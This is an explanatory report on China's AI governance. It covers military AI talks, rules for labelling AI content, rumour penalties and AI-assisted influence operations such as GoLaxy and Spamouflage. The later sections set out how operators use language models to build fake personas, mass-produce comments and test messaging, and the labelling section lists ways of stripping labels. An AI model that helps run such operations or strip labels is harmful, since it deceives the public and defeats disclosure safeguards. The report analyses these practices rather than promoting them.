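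Neither country has shown much interest in going further. In 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore.

### The military AI summits and the Geneva talks

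The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a non-binding document, but China endorsed only the first.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | No | Yes |
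| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February | No | No |

China still sent a delegation to A Coruña, Spain. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, its leader, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that China would maintain "policy transparency" and stay out of an AI arms race. He announced no new rules for the PLA.

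Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper Beijing Daily, was franker than Li. According to Geopolitechs' summary of his article, Jin wrote that the declaration's principles were vague and could lock in Western countries' lead. He added that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed to keep room for its own research and deployment. Jin does not speak for the government, but his last reason fits China's conduct better than an objection to vague language does, since the declaration China signed in 2023 was not binding either.

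The American refusal had other causes. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

Most UN members want to move toward a treaty on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly adopted its latest resolution on the subject on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN library's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In it, states asked members of the conventional weapons convention to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) explained after the committee vote. The resolution does not oblige any country to change its weapons.

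China prefers to keep the matter inside the convention. In a working paper, it called the convention "the most appropriate forum" and stressed consensus and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns (China, 2025). Because the convention requires consensus, any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. China can therefore veto limits it dislikes, as can the United States and Russia.

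The members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a conference that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped would open negotiations on binding rules. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed such negotiations, without success. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Activists blamed the United States and Russia for weakening the text. The outcome suits China, whatever position it took during the week, because the talks will continue in its preferred forum and the PLA has no new obligations in the meantime.

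### The Shenzhen understanding

Two days before the Geneva conference ended, Xi and President Donald Trump met in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, which the Trump administration calls "SI", for "super intelligence". He described it in three ways, all of which appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

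- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- No major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different rules. The first would require a person to take part every time a drone picked a target. The second would let drones pick targets on their own in minor actions. The third would let a general order an offensive and then leave the choice of every target to the software.

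The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), an Indian report, cites China's state news agency, Xinhua, as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quotation does not mention military decisions. Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, when he called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). He may have agreed to something more specific in Shenzhen, but the remarks Xinhua reported do not confirm it.

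Bessent was well placed to know what the leaders discussed. He is the lead American official on relations with China and travelled to Asia with Trump, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He also had reason to make the result sound important, since he presented it as one of the trip's major achievements. Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails", and the White House did not answer a request for more detail, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

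Even a signed version would need to define "involved". It could mean that a person examines the evidence and chooses each target, that a person has a few seconds to cancel an attack the software has already chosen, or only that a person switched the system on. The PLA has asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. If its operator pressed a single button to approve 80 targets, the PLA could say that a human was involved, even though nobody had looked at most of the targets.

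The word "major" is just as vague. A nuclear strike or an invasion of Taiwan would certainly count, but it is much less clear whether a drone attack on one patrol boat would, or a cyberattack that shuts down a port without killing anyone. An action that might be minor in itself, such as an autonomous drone sinking a patrol boat in the Taiwan Strait, could also start a war.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He expects repeated fatal mistakes until a catastrophic one forces a change. Liao also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without them, negotiators will find it hard to choose which decisions to reserve for humans.

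### Why the limits are hard to verify

Arms control works best when inspectors have something physical to examine. At a chemical plant, for example, they can take samples and check whether the equipment matches what the government has declared. According to the 2025 white paper, China had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants. China's acceptance of these visits suggests that it does not oppose all outside inspection.

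An inspector who examined a drone would learn much less. A software setting determines whether the drone needs a human's approval to attack, and the hardware can be the same either way. The PLA could show inspectors software that always requires approval, then replace it after they left. To rule this out, inspectors would have to check the software on every drone, and again after every update.

Neither military would want the other to see its code, because an opponent could learn which shapes or signals confuse the system and design decoys to match. Jin made a similar point about the A Coruña declaration, saying that military AI involves such sensitive secrets that rules are extremely difficult to verify or enforce. He called the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if they kept to the limits, but each fears that the other will cheat and gain an advantage.

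Observers also could not tell whether a drone attacked on its own by watching it in use, because it would look the same as one whose operator had just pressed a button. The drone's computer records might show the difference, but the country under suspicion controls them and could alter or withhold them.

The Shenzhen understanding is unverifiable, as was an earlier promise between China and the United States. In June 1998 they declared that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. A missile's target is data in a computer that a crew can reload, so neither side could be sure that the other had kept its word. The declaration may have improved relations for a while, but generals could not rely on it in their planning.

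China named the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a model for its proposed ban, but that treaty has no inspection system. China's 2022 paper instead recommended that countries share experience through case studies and scenario workshops. Such meetings could help the two militaries agree on what "human control" means without requiring either side to reveal its code, but they would not show whether either side was keeping its promises.

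### Beijing's reply to its critics

Chinese commentators respond to criticism of China by pointing to American conduct. Jin argued that the United States avoids binding rules to protect its lead, keep its plans for autonomous weapons ambiguous and write the rules with its allies alone. There is some evidence that it avoids such rules. The United States refused to sign in A Coruña, and activists named it among the countries that blocked stronger language in Geneva. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Frudd reported that two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement in American weapon systems had not passed.

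American reluctance cannot explain why China refused to endorse the 2024 Seoul summit's document, because the United States endorsed it. The document was not binding, so China also had less to lose by signing it than by signing a treaty.

Beijing has a stronger case when it says that one country cannot safely accept strict limits alone. If the PLA required a person to approve every target while American drones chose their own, it might lose engagements in which seconds matter. But some limits would put the PLA at little military disadvantage. Without Washington's agreement, the Central Military Commission could publish its procedure for testing AI weapons, or state what its drones do when they lose contact with their operators.

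## How does China police AI-generated misinformation at home?

China's civilian regulators have a great deal of power over what ordinary people post online, though they have no authority over the PLA. Companies must label AI-generated material so that viewers can recognise it, and police punish people who spread false reports, whether or not they used AI. Labels are easy to remove, so the authorities also rely heavily on periodic clean-up campaigns.

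### The labelling rules

Since 2020, Chinese rules have required a prominent label on AI-made audio and video, but they did not explain what counted as prominent, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026). Broader rules took effect in January 2023 and cover "deep synthesis", the legal term for generating or altering text, images, sound or video with AI. Under these rules, all AI output must have an implicit label, which is a hidden mark in the file's data. If the output could mislead the public, the service must also add an explicit label that people can see or hear. Services must also verify their users' real names, as Legal 500 notes.

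The labelling measures of September 2025 specify how to label AI-generated content. Under the English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a video needs a notice on its opening screen or beside the player. An audio clip can have a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The implicit, or hidden, label goes into the metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file, and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number. The State Administration for Market Regulation's mandatory standard, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), adds technical details, which according to OCPL include the size of the visible label and how to write the hidden one into each type of file.

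The CAC chose metadata because it is cheap. A digital watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture itself, is harder to remove, but many small websites lack the skill to handle one, so the measures only encourage watermarks. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, explained this choice in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). To save costs, the CAC also has the metadata record only the last platform that carried a file, so investigators cannot use it to trace a video back through every site where it appeared.

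### One fake flood, step by step

On 23 July 2026, police in Pengshan, a district in Sichuan province, found a short video that appeared to show a local park flooded during a routine online patrol. According to a state television report reprinted in Qianlong's *视频丨AI生成视频拼接虚假场景 这些涉台风信息都是谣言！* (2026), a resident surnamed Li had photographed the park with his phone, uploaded the picture to an AI app and entered prompts about a flood. He posted the result with a local location tag and told commenters that it showed the park. The broadcaster did not mention labels, so the steps below describe what the rules required, which may differ from what the companies did.

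The company behind the AI app had to put an implicit label in the picture's metadata. It also had to put a visible mark on the picture, because a realistic flood could easily mislead people. Li could have asked for a copy without the visible mark. Article 9 of the measures allows this if the company reminds the user of his own duty to label and keeps a log for at least six months. The implicit label must still stay in the file.

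When Li uploaded the video, he had to declare that he had used AI. Since May 2026, regulators have also told platforms to make users deal with labels before a short video goes online, with six compulsory categories that include AI-generated and fictional material, as MLex (2026) reported. The platform then had to check the metadata and sort the video into one of three groups:

- Confirmed: the metadata contains an implicit label. The platform adds a notice that the content is AI-generated.
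- Possible: the platform finds no implicit label, but the user has declared the use of AI. The notice says that the content may be AI-generated.
- Suspected: the platform finds neither, but it detects a visible label or other traces of AI. The notice says that it suspects AI.

In all three cases the platform also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata.

It is unclear how thoroughly platforms must check for suspected AI content. OCPL reads the measures as requiring platforms to detect it, but Yu wrote that they do not make detection mandatory. The text of Article 6 is closer to Yu's reading. It requires platforms to check the metadata, but they have to add the "suspected" notice only if they have already detected signs of AI generation. A platform with a poor detector could therefore miss most unlabelled fakes without breaking the rule.

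A notice leaves the video online. Users can complain to the platform, or to a public reporting service for AI abuses that the CAC opened in June 2026, and the platform can then delete the video or close the account. In Pengshan the police acted on their own. Officers visited the park, found the water level normal and the roads undamaged, and traced the post to Li. They gave him an administrative penalty and ordered him to delete the video. Labelling the video might not have spared him the penalty, because no provision in the measures makes a false disaster report lawful if it is labelled.

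### The same video from a private model

If Li had instead downloaded an open-weight image model and run it on his own computer, the measures would not have applied to him, because they cover companies that provide online services. His software would not have had to add either kind of label, and no company would have had a log of what he typed.

Li would still have had to declare the use of AI when he posted the video, but someone trying to pass off a fake flood as real has no reason to do so. The platform would have found no implicit label and no declaration, so it would have had to rely on its detector. If the detector missed the video, viewers would have received no warning.

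The measures forbid people to remove labels maliciously or supply tools for removing them, but have no specific rule for models that never add labels. Regulators could require developers to build labelling into the models they release, though users could remove it like any other safeguard.

The police could still have investigated, because platforms check their users' identities and officers could have inspected the park in the same way. But a label is meant to warn people before they believe a video, and the police usually act afterwards. Local users were already sharing the Pengshan video when officers noticed it.

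Most people who want to avoid labels have easier ways to do it. A screenshot, a format conversion or an export from editing software can delete the metadata, and OCPL found tools for erasing visible marks on the shopping site Taobao and the code-sharing site GitHub. Dreamina, a video and image service from Douyin's owner ByteDance, puts visible marks on free users' output but not on paying users'. The overseas version of ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 adds no visible mark by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network. In February 2026, promoters were advertising Seedance's watermark-free downloads in the same week that the CAC announced a crackdown on unlabelled content, according to ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*.

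### Do the labels work?

Yu wrote that in the first four months services such as Doubao and DeepSeek labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and that platforms such as Douyin and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million. These official figures show that companies built the system and use it, but not what share of AI content on the platforms has a label, because nobody counted the posts without one. Comparing the two figures doesn't reveal that share either, since people never post most of what a chatbot writes for them.

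There appears to be no published independent audit of labelling on Chinese platforms, but informal checks suggest that many AI videos go unlabelled. A ChinaTalk researcher found many such videos on Xiaohongshu (RedNote) in February 2026, and OCPL still found them there and on WeChat in early June. Neither took a systematic sample, so their findings cannot show what share of AI videos go unlabelled.

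The closest audit concerns Douyin's sister platform, TikTok. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that 58 per cent of the AI content in a first collection of TikTok posts had no label, and 41 per cent in a second. The wording of only one label indicated that TikTok had added it; the others came from creators. TikTok was not under the Chinese measures, so the percentages may not hold for Douyin, but the audit shows how much a labelling system can depend on creators' honesty. European regulators also lack data on labelling. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of labelling under EU law, concluded that the platforms' official disclosures do not reveal how much synthetic media they identify or label.

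Detection software cannot fully replace honest users. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91 per cent on images made entirely by AI but 55 per cent on real photographs partly altered by AI. Li's picture began as a real photograph of the park, so it may have been harder to detect. Detectors trained on one model's output can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from an unfamiliar model. Xu Xiaoke, a professor at Beijing Normal University, told the BBC that detection still lags behind generation, according to Outlook India's *How AI Deepfakes Are Complicating Disaster Response In China*.

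Platforms also put AI notices on work that people made themselves. Some digital artists in China now stream themselves drawing to prove they do not use AI. A stricter detector would catch more fakes but wrongly flag more artists, and the mandatory standard gives no acceptable rate for either error. The Chinese law journal article *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* criticises the measures for lacking rules on remedies. An artist who loses viewers because of a wrong label therefore has no clear remedy.

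A label that works technically may still not change what people believe. In an official survey by TC260's secretariat one month after the measures took effect, 60 per cent of respondents said labels were an effective warning and helped them identify AI content. The survey recorded opinions and did not test whether respondents could tell a fake from a real video. The TikTok audit found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts. This is some reason to doubt that labels slow a video's spread, but it does not show whether viewers believed the videos, since people may share a video they know is fake. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, a planned experiment on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, would test belief more directly. The researchers intend to assign users to groups at random and measure how credible they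 find content with AI tags.

### Penalties for spreading rumours

Chinese police use two laws against people who post false reports, both printed in Xinhua's *公安机关持续严厉打击编造传播涉汛等涉灾网络谣言，公布15起典型案例* (2026). Under Article 29 of the public security law, they can detain a person for five to ten days for deliberately spreading rumours or falsely reporting a disaster, and add a fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $150). In minor cases, the penalty is up to five days' detention or the same fine. The Criminal Law covers false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters and police emergencies that seriously disrupt social order. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven if the consequences are serious.

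In one of the more serious cases of 2026, a user surnamed Ma made an AI video of visitors fleeing as the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie, a tourist attraction in Hunan province, broke apart. Ma's caption advised people to stay at home. Police took criminal measures against Ma, as they did against the maker of the Guangzhou night-market video and a man who used AI to pose as a police officer. The other seven cases on the same police list ended in administrative penalties, according to IT之家. They included a false report of a norovirus outbreak and an invented story about a swapped university entrance exam paper.

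Using AI does not seem to determine how severe the penalty is. In July 2026, Guangzhou police criminally detained a user surnamed Peng for reposting flood footage from an earlier year with a caption about watching the sea from the front door. A user in nearby Qingyuan who made an AI video of a flooded distillery received only an administrative penalty. Both cases are in ifeng's *公安机关严厉打击编造传播涉汛等涉灾网络谣言，公布25起典型案例* (2026). The police did not explain the difference, so other users can hardly predict which penalty they would face.

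Only three of the fifteen cases that police published on 10 August 2026 involved AI, and labelling AI content would not have helped with the other twelve. AI cases were also a minority in the July list of twenty. Police choose which cases to publish, so these lists are not a reliable sample, but national figures also suggest that AI cases are a minority. Police had solved more than 11,000 online rumour cases in their 2026 campaign by September, and they reported about 170 AI cases for the first half of the year. Even if the number of AI cases had doubled by September, they would have made up only about 3 per cent of the total.

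### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC announces figures for its campaigns. The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports the results of the first phase of the 2025 campaign. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) covers a smaller action before the Lunar New Year. Yicai Global (2026) covers a drive to label short videos, many of which did not involve AI.

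The campaign that began in April 2026 was larger. Its first phase dealt with the failures of registration, review and labelling mentioned earlier and with data poisoning, which means planting misleading material in the data an AI system uses, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the second phase targeted false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to children.

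| Action | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Products, websites or apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI campaign, first phase, April–June 2025 | 960,000 | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| Unlabelled AI content, February 2026 | 543,000 | 13,421 | Not given |
| Short-video labels, January–May 2026 | 520,000 | 68,000 | Not given |
| AI campaign, first phase, from April 2026 | 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 |
| AI campaign, second phase, to 2 September 2026 | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 |

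The CAC claimed 6 million items for the first phase of its 2026 campaign and 5.61 million for the second, or about 11.6 million altogether. HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) lists the two phases separately, but some reports wrongly present the second figure as the total for the whole campaign.

This shows that the CAC can make companies act quickly and on a large scale, but not how much misinformation remains. Chinese internet users upload more than 130 million videos a day, according to OCPL, so the items removed in about four months equal less than a tenth of one day's videos. The totals also mix false reports with vulgar videos and other violations, and the CAC does not publish how many removals were mistakes. A rising total could mean that enforcement has improved, people are posting more fakes, or officials have changed what they count.

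The counting methods clearly differ. China Daily reported that platforms in Zhejiang province alone intercepted and removed more than 25.5 million items during one phase of the 2025 campaign, about 27 times the national figure for that phase. Xiaohongshu says that between January and April 2026 it acted against more than 800,000 accounts run by AI, ten times as many as the CAC reported for both phases of that year's campaign. The national totals may leave out most of what platforms remove on their own initiative.

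Platforms do part of this policing for commercial reasons. In February, Xiaohongshu announced that it would limit the reach of AI posts whose creators had not declared them, after users complained about realistic Seedance videos that impersonated public figures (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). Its business depends on users believing they are talking to other people. A platform that earns money from traffic alone has less reason to look for fakes between enforcement campaigns.

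### Who decides what is false?

Critics object that the authorities define "false information", so they can use the same powers to remove true but unwelcome speech. The police lists give some reason for concern. After floods in Guangxi in July 2026, a man surnamed Huang wrote that many people had died in one county and that officials had not disclosed the deaths. Police punished him for fabricating information. They also punished a woman surnamed Lin for writing that relief supplies and money had not reached the victims. Both claims may have been false, but the police published no death toll or delivery records that readers could use to check them.

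Some punished posts were jokes or complaints more than attempts to deceive. In June 2026 the PLA's news centre announced action against accounts that had made AI spoofs of the defence ministry's spokesman because, it said, the spoofs damaged the military's image, according to HKCNA's *中國處置一批利用AI製作生成涉軍虛假信息賬號* (2026). Few viewers would have mistaken a spoof for a real press conference. In Huizhou, police punished two people over AI-made posts about a courier who still had ten meals to deliver in a typhoon. The scenes were invented, but the posts raised a real concern about the safety of delivery workers in storms.

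The CAC also acts against speech that makes no false claims. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) describes a campaign against gloomy posts. Weeks before the CAC announced it, several video bloggers lost their accounts after showing how they lived cheaply without regular jobs. The 2026 AI campaign also targeted "digital swill", which covers confused or low-quality AI material as well as content with "harmful values", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Whether a value is harmful is a political judgement that fact-checking cannot settle.

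Similar controls affect what AI models will write. The interim measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that damages the national image. Developers leave sensitive material out of the training data and filter the answers, and officials check the results before launch. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites tests by the media-monitoring company NewsGuard and others in which leading Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan or Xi Jinping, evaded them, or repeated the government's position. Three European assessments also found distorted answers about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Wang does not report how many questions were asked or how often the models refused, so these tests show that the restrictions exist but not how often users would encounter them.

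Political restrictions can survive in copies of a model that the CAC does not supervise. Wang cites a China Media Project study in which some foreign companies tried to remove pro-Party bias from a DeepSeek model, not always successfully. Another study by the same group found that a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. A private copy of a Chinese model may therefore escape the labelling rules but keep the political restrictions, because developers build the restrictions into the model, while a service adds the label to each file.

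Defenders of China's rules can point to harm caused by misinformation. A false report that the whole city of Qinzhou would lose power on 6 July 2026 led some residents to hoard goods, according to 聯合新聞網. Other people used AI to forge notices closing schools and businesses, or to alter a city's safety instructions for deliveries during a typhoon. Anyone who trusted such a notice could have made dangerous decisions. One man made AI-generated receipts for donations to flood victims to win his followers' trust. Any government would respond to some of these cases, and fast action matters most during a disaster, when residents have little time to check what they read.

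Defenders can also argue that labels do not favour any political view. An AI video that praises the government must be labelled just like one that criticises it. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, says the aim is to stop as much false and harmful information as possible without spoiling the user's experience, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

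This is a good defence of the visible label, which informs viewers and leaves the post online, but a weaker defence of the implicit label. The reference number in a file, together with the provider's logs and real-name checks, could help police identify the author of a political joke as easily as the maker of a fraudulent video. How much this matters depends on what the police are allowed to punish.

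The defence of the rumour laws works only when the authorities can show that a report was false. In Pengshan, officers went to the park and found no flood, which any resident could have confirmed. Huang's claim about hidden deaths was much harder for outsiders to check, and the officials he accused of hiding them belonged to the same state as the police who punished him. Punishing such claims may prevent some panic, but it also discourages people from reporting a disaster that officials really are concealing.

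## Do China's rules stop AI influence operations aimed abroad?

China's rules do little to stop influence operations aimed at foreigners. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion by disguising who is speaking. Foreign investigators have linked some of the best-documented Chinese operations to the police, who also punish false posts at home. Others appear to come from companies that work for local governments. AI has made such operations cheaper to run, although most of the posts investigators have traced reached almost nobody.

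### How AI changes an influence operation

Suppose an operator in China wants Taiwanese voters to believe that their government's energy policy will cause blackouts. The operator first has to find people who might believe it. Software can collect public profiles and sort them by age, job and political views. China-linked users have asked ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, for code to extract profiles and follower lists from the social networks X and Bluesky, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing’s Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025).

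A language model can turn one claim into hundreds of short comments, some written as if by a worried parent and others as if by an engineer. It helps most with languages that few Chinese operators know well. A shortage of staff with good foreign-language skills was one of the limits on earlier campaigns, according to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute.

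The comments also have to appear to come from real people. OpenAI banned the accounts of one group that had posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors, according to its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). On Facebook, the group planned to build up accounts with posts about daily life and have the accounts interact with one another.

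When somebody disagrees, a simple bot repeats its message, but a language model can generate a reply to the objection. A Taiwanese reader who writes that the power supply is fine, for example, might receive an invented story about an outage in the next district. Ohlberg found that fully automatic systems still seem to be largely in testing, and that people run most accounts with the help of software.

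Finally, the operator measures which posts people share and writes more posts like those. The group that OpenAI banned planned repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences. AI can speed up all of this work, but it does not give a new account followers.

### The "three warfares" and public opinion work

In 2003 the Party and military leadership approved the "three warfares" as part of the PLA's political work. Public opinion warfare uses the media to build support for China's actions. Psychological warfare tries to weaken an opponent's will to fight, and legal warfare uses the law to justify what China does and constrain the other side. False reports of blackouts in Taiwan would serve the first two. In 2005 the PLA founded a base in the coastal city of Fuzhou to conduct the three warfares against Taiwan. The PLA has more recently stressed "cognitive domain operations", which try to change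 how people perceive a conflict and what they decide to do about it.

The Party also has a domestic reason to manipulate opinion, because it treats public anger as a threat to its rule. Since 2016 it has required government offices at every level to respond quickly to online criticism. Ohlberg describes how courts, hospitals and tax offices therefore buy monitoring software. Many vendors of this software also sell systems for directing online commenters. Criticism can start among Chinese people abroad, so even minor cities now want software that covers Western platforms and can control thousands of fake accounts.

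An operation that looks like military strategy may therefore be the work of a local office worried about its reputation. Recent public evidence points to the police and their suppliers more often than to the PLA, perhaps partly because military and intelligence units rarely publish details of what they buy.

### GoLaxy

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that says it uses AI to analyse public opinion. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on internal GoLaxy documents that researchers at Vanderbilt University had uncovered. Goldstein and Benson have since published the files in *The GoLaxy Documents*, though their archive page does not explain how they obtained them.

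According to Lawfare, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates fake personas. GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). To avoid detection, each persona posts from a single device and keeps to one time zone, as a real person usually would.

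*GoLaxy in the News* (The Wire China, 2025) reports that GoLaxy denies being affiliated with any government agency or giving technical support to Beijing's activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The denial of government ties is hard to accept because the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, founded the company, and GoLaxy's chairman is also deputy director of the academy's computing institute. Ohlberg adds that GoLaxy has publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients. Benson told The Record that the company claims in the documents to serve China's national security.

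How much GoLaxy has done is less certain. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) states that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and quotes Benson as saying that the old limits of cost, scale and human labour "no longer apply". But the company's files record trouble creating Facebook personas and a shortage of money. Ohlberg cites other researchers who found that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. A profile of a member of Congress is evidence that somebody collected data, but not that anyone used it to send a tailored message.

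### Spamouflage and the "cyber special operations"

Spamouflage is a network of fake accounts that has attacked Hong Kong protesters, harassed dissidents abroad and tried to influence Taiwanese elections. In August 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, attributed it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. In 2022 the network also attacked Lynas, an Australian company that planned a rare-earths plant in Texas, and later two North American companies in the same industry.

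The most detailed evidence about such work comes from a single ChatGPT user. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. According to these reports, the user's province had 300 operators, and other provinces had similar teams. The province's teams had also experimented with open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

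In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. The ideas included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

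OpenAI then searched for traces of the campaign and found that a rare hashtag from the status report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", had appeared on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv in late October. The user had also mentioned a website that exposed the personal details of more than 20 dissidents. The site's unusual name matched one that OpenAI had tied to Spamouflage in 2024.

These matches make it very likely that the user knew about real operations. The user's link to law enforcement is harder to check, because outsiders cannot read the conversations. The staffing figures may also be too high, since officials have reason to impress their superiors. Operators of a Russian campaign asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

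### Contractors and unidentified operators

OpenAI's June 2026 report covers two groups with weaker links to the state. The first wrote comments and made images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills in the United States. OpenAI judged that its members probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second group made cartoons about American tariffs and told ChatGPT to show President Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. Its members used vocabulary typical of China's police system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

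OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs data centres, and because a network connected to the second group spread false claims that ChatGPT had leaked user data. But OpenAI conceded that the first group was exploiting real public concerns, and that neither campaign seemed to have spread beyond its own accounts.

| Operation | Likely operator | Main evidence | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
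| GoLaxy's personas | Company with ties to a state academy | Leaked internal documents | Accounts at an early stage |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Chinese law enforcement | One user's ChatGPT conversations and matching posts | At most 4 views per YouTube video and 108 per Pixiv meme |
| Data-centre comments | Private contractor for provincial governments | Prompts and uploaded work reports | Little or no engagement |
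| Tariff cartoons | Not established | Police vocabulary in prompts | Little or no engagement |

OpenAI finds only the operators who use its models. In June 2025 it said it had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably from China, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). A team that runs a Chinese model on its own computers would leave no usage records with OpenAI. The operations that investigators find may also be clumsier than the ones they miss, so the low figures in the table may understate what the better operators achieve.

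### Evidence from Taiwan

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its top intelligence agency, reported more than 2.5 million pieces of false or disputed information from China in the first nine months of 2026, about 48 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). The bureau said that China used AI-generated videos and gathered information on candidates and polls with AI. The total doesn't measure how many people saw or believed each item. "Disputed" is also a broad category, and the bureau works for a government that the posts attack.

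The evidence is more direct for one Chinese content farm, a website that mass-produces articles. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) reports that a researcher's team found part of an AI prompt left in one of its posts. The prompt asked for an article for Taiwanese readers, in traditional characters and no longer than 500 words. The operators deleted the line within two minutes, but it stayed in the post's editing history. This is good evidence that the site used AI to target Taiwan, but it does not show who paid for the article.

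Jao also describes a network of China-based accounts that Meta reported removing in March 2026. The operators connected through Taiwanese internet addresses, spent $15,000 on advertisements and ran Facebook pages that criticised Taiwan's ruling party. They seem to have coordinated the accounts by hand, so not all Chinese operations depend on AI.

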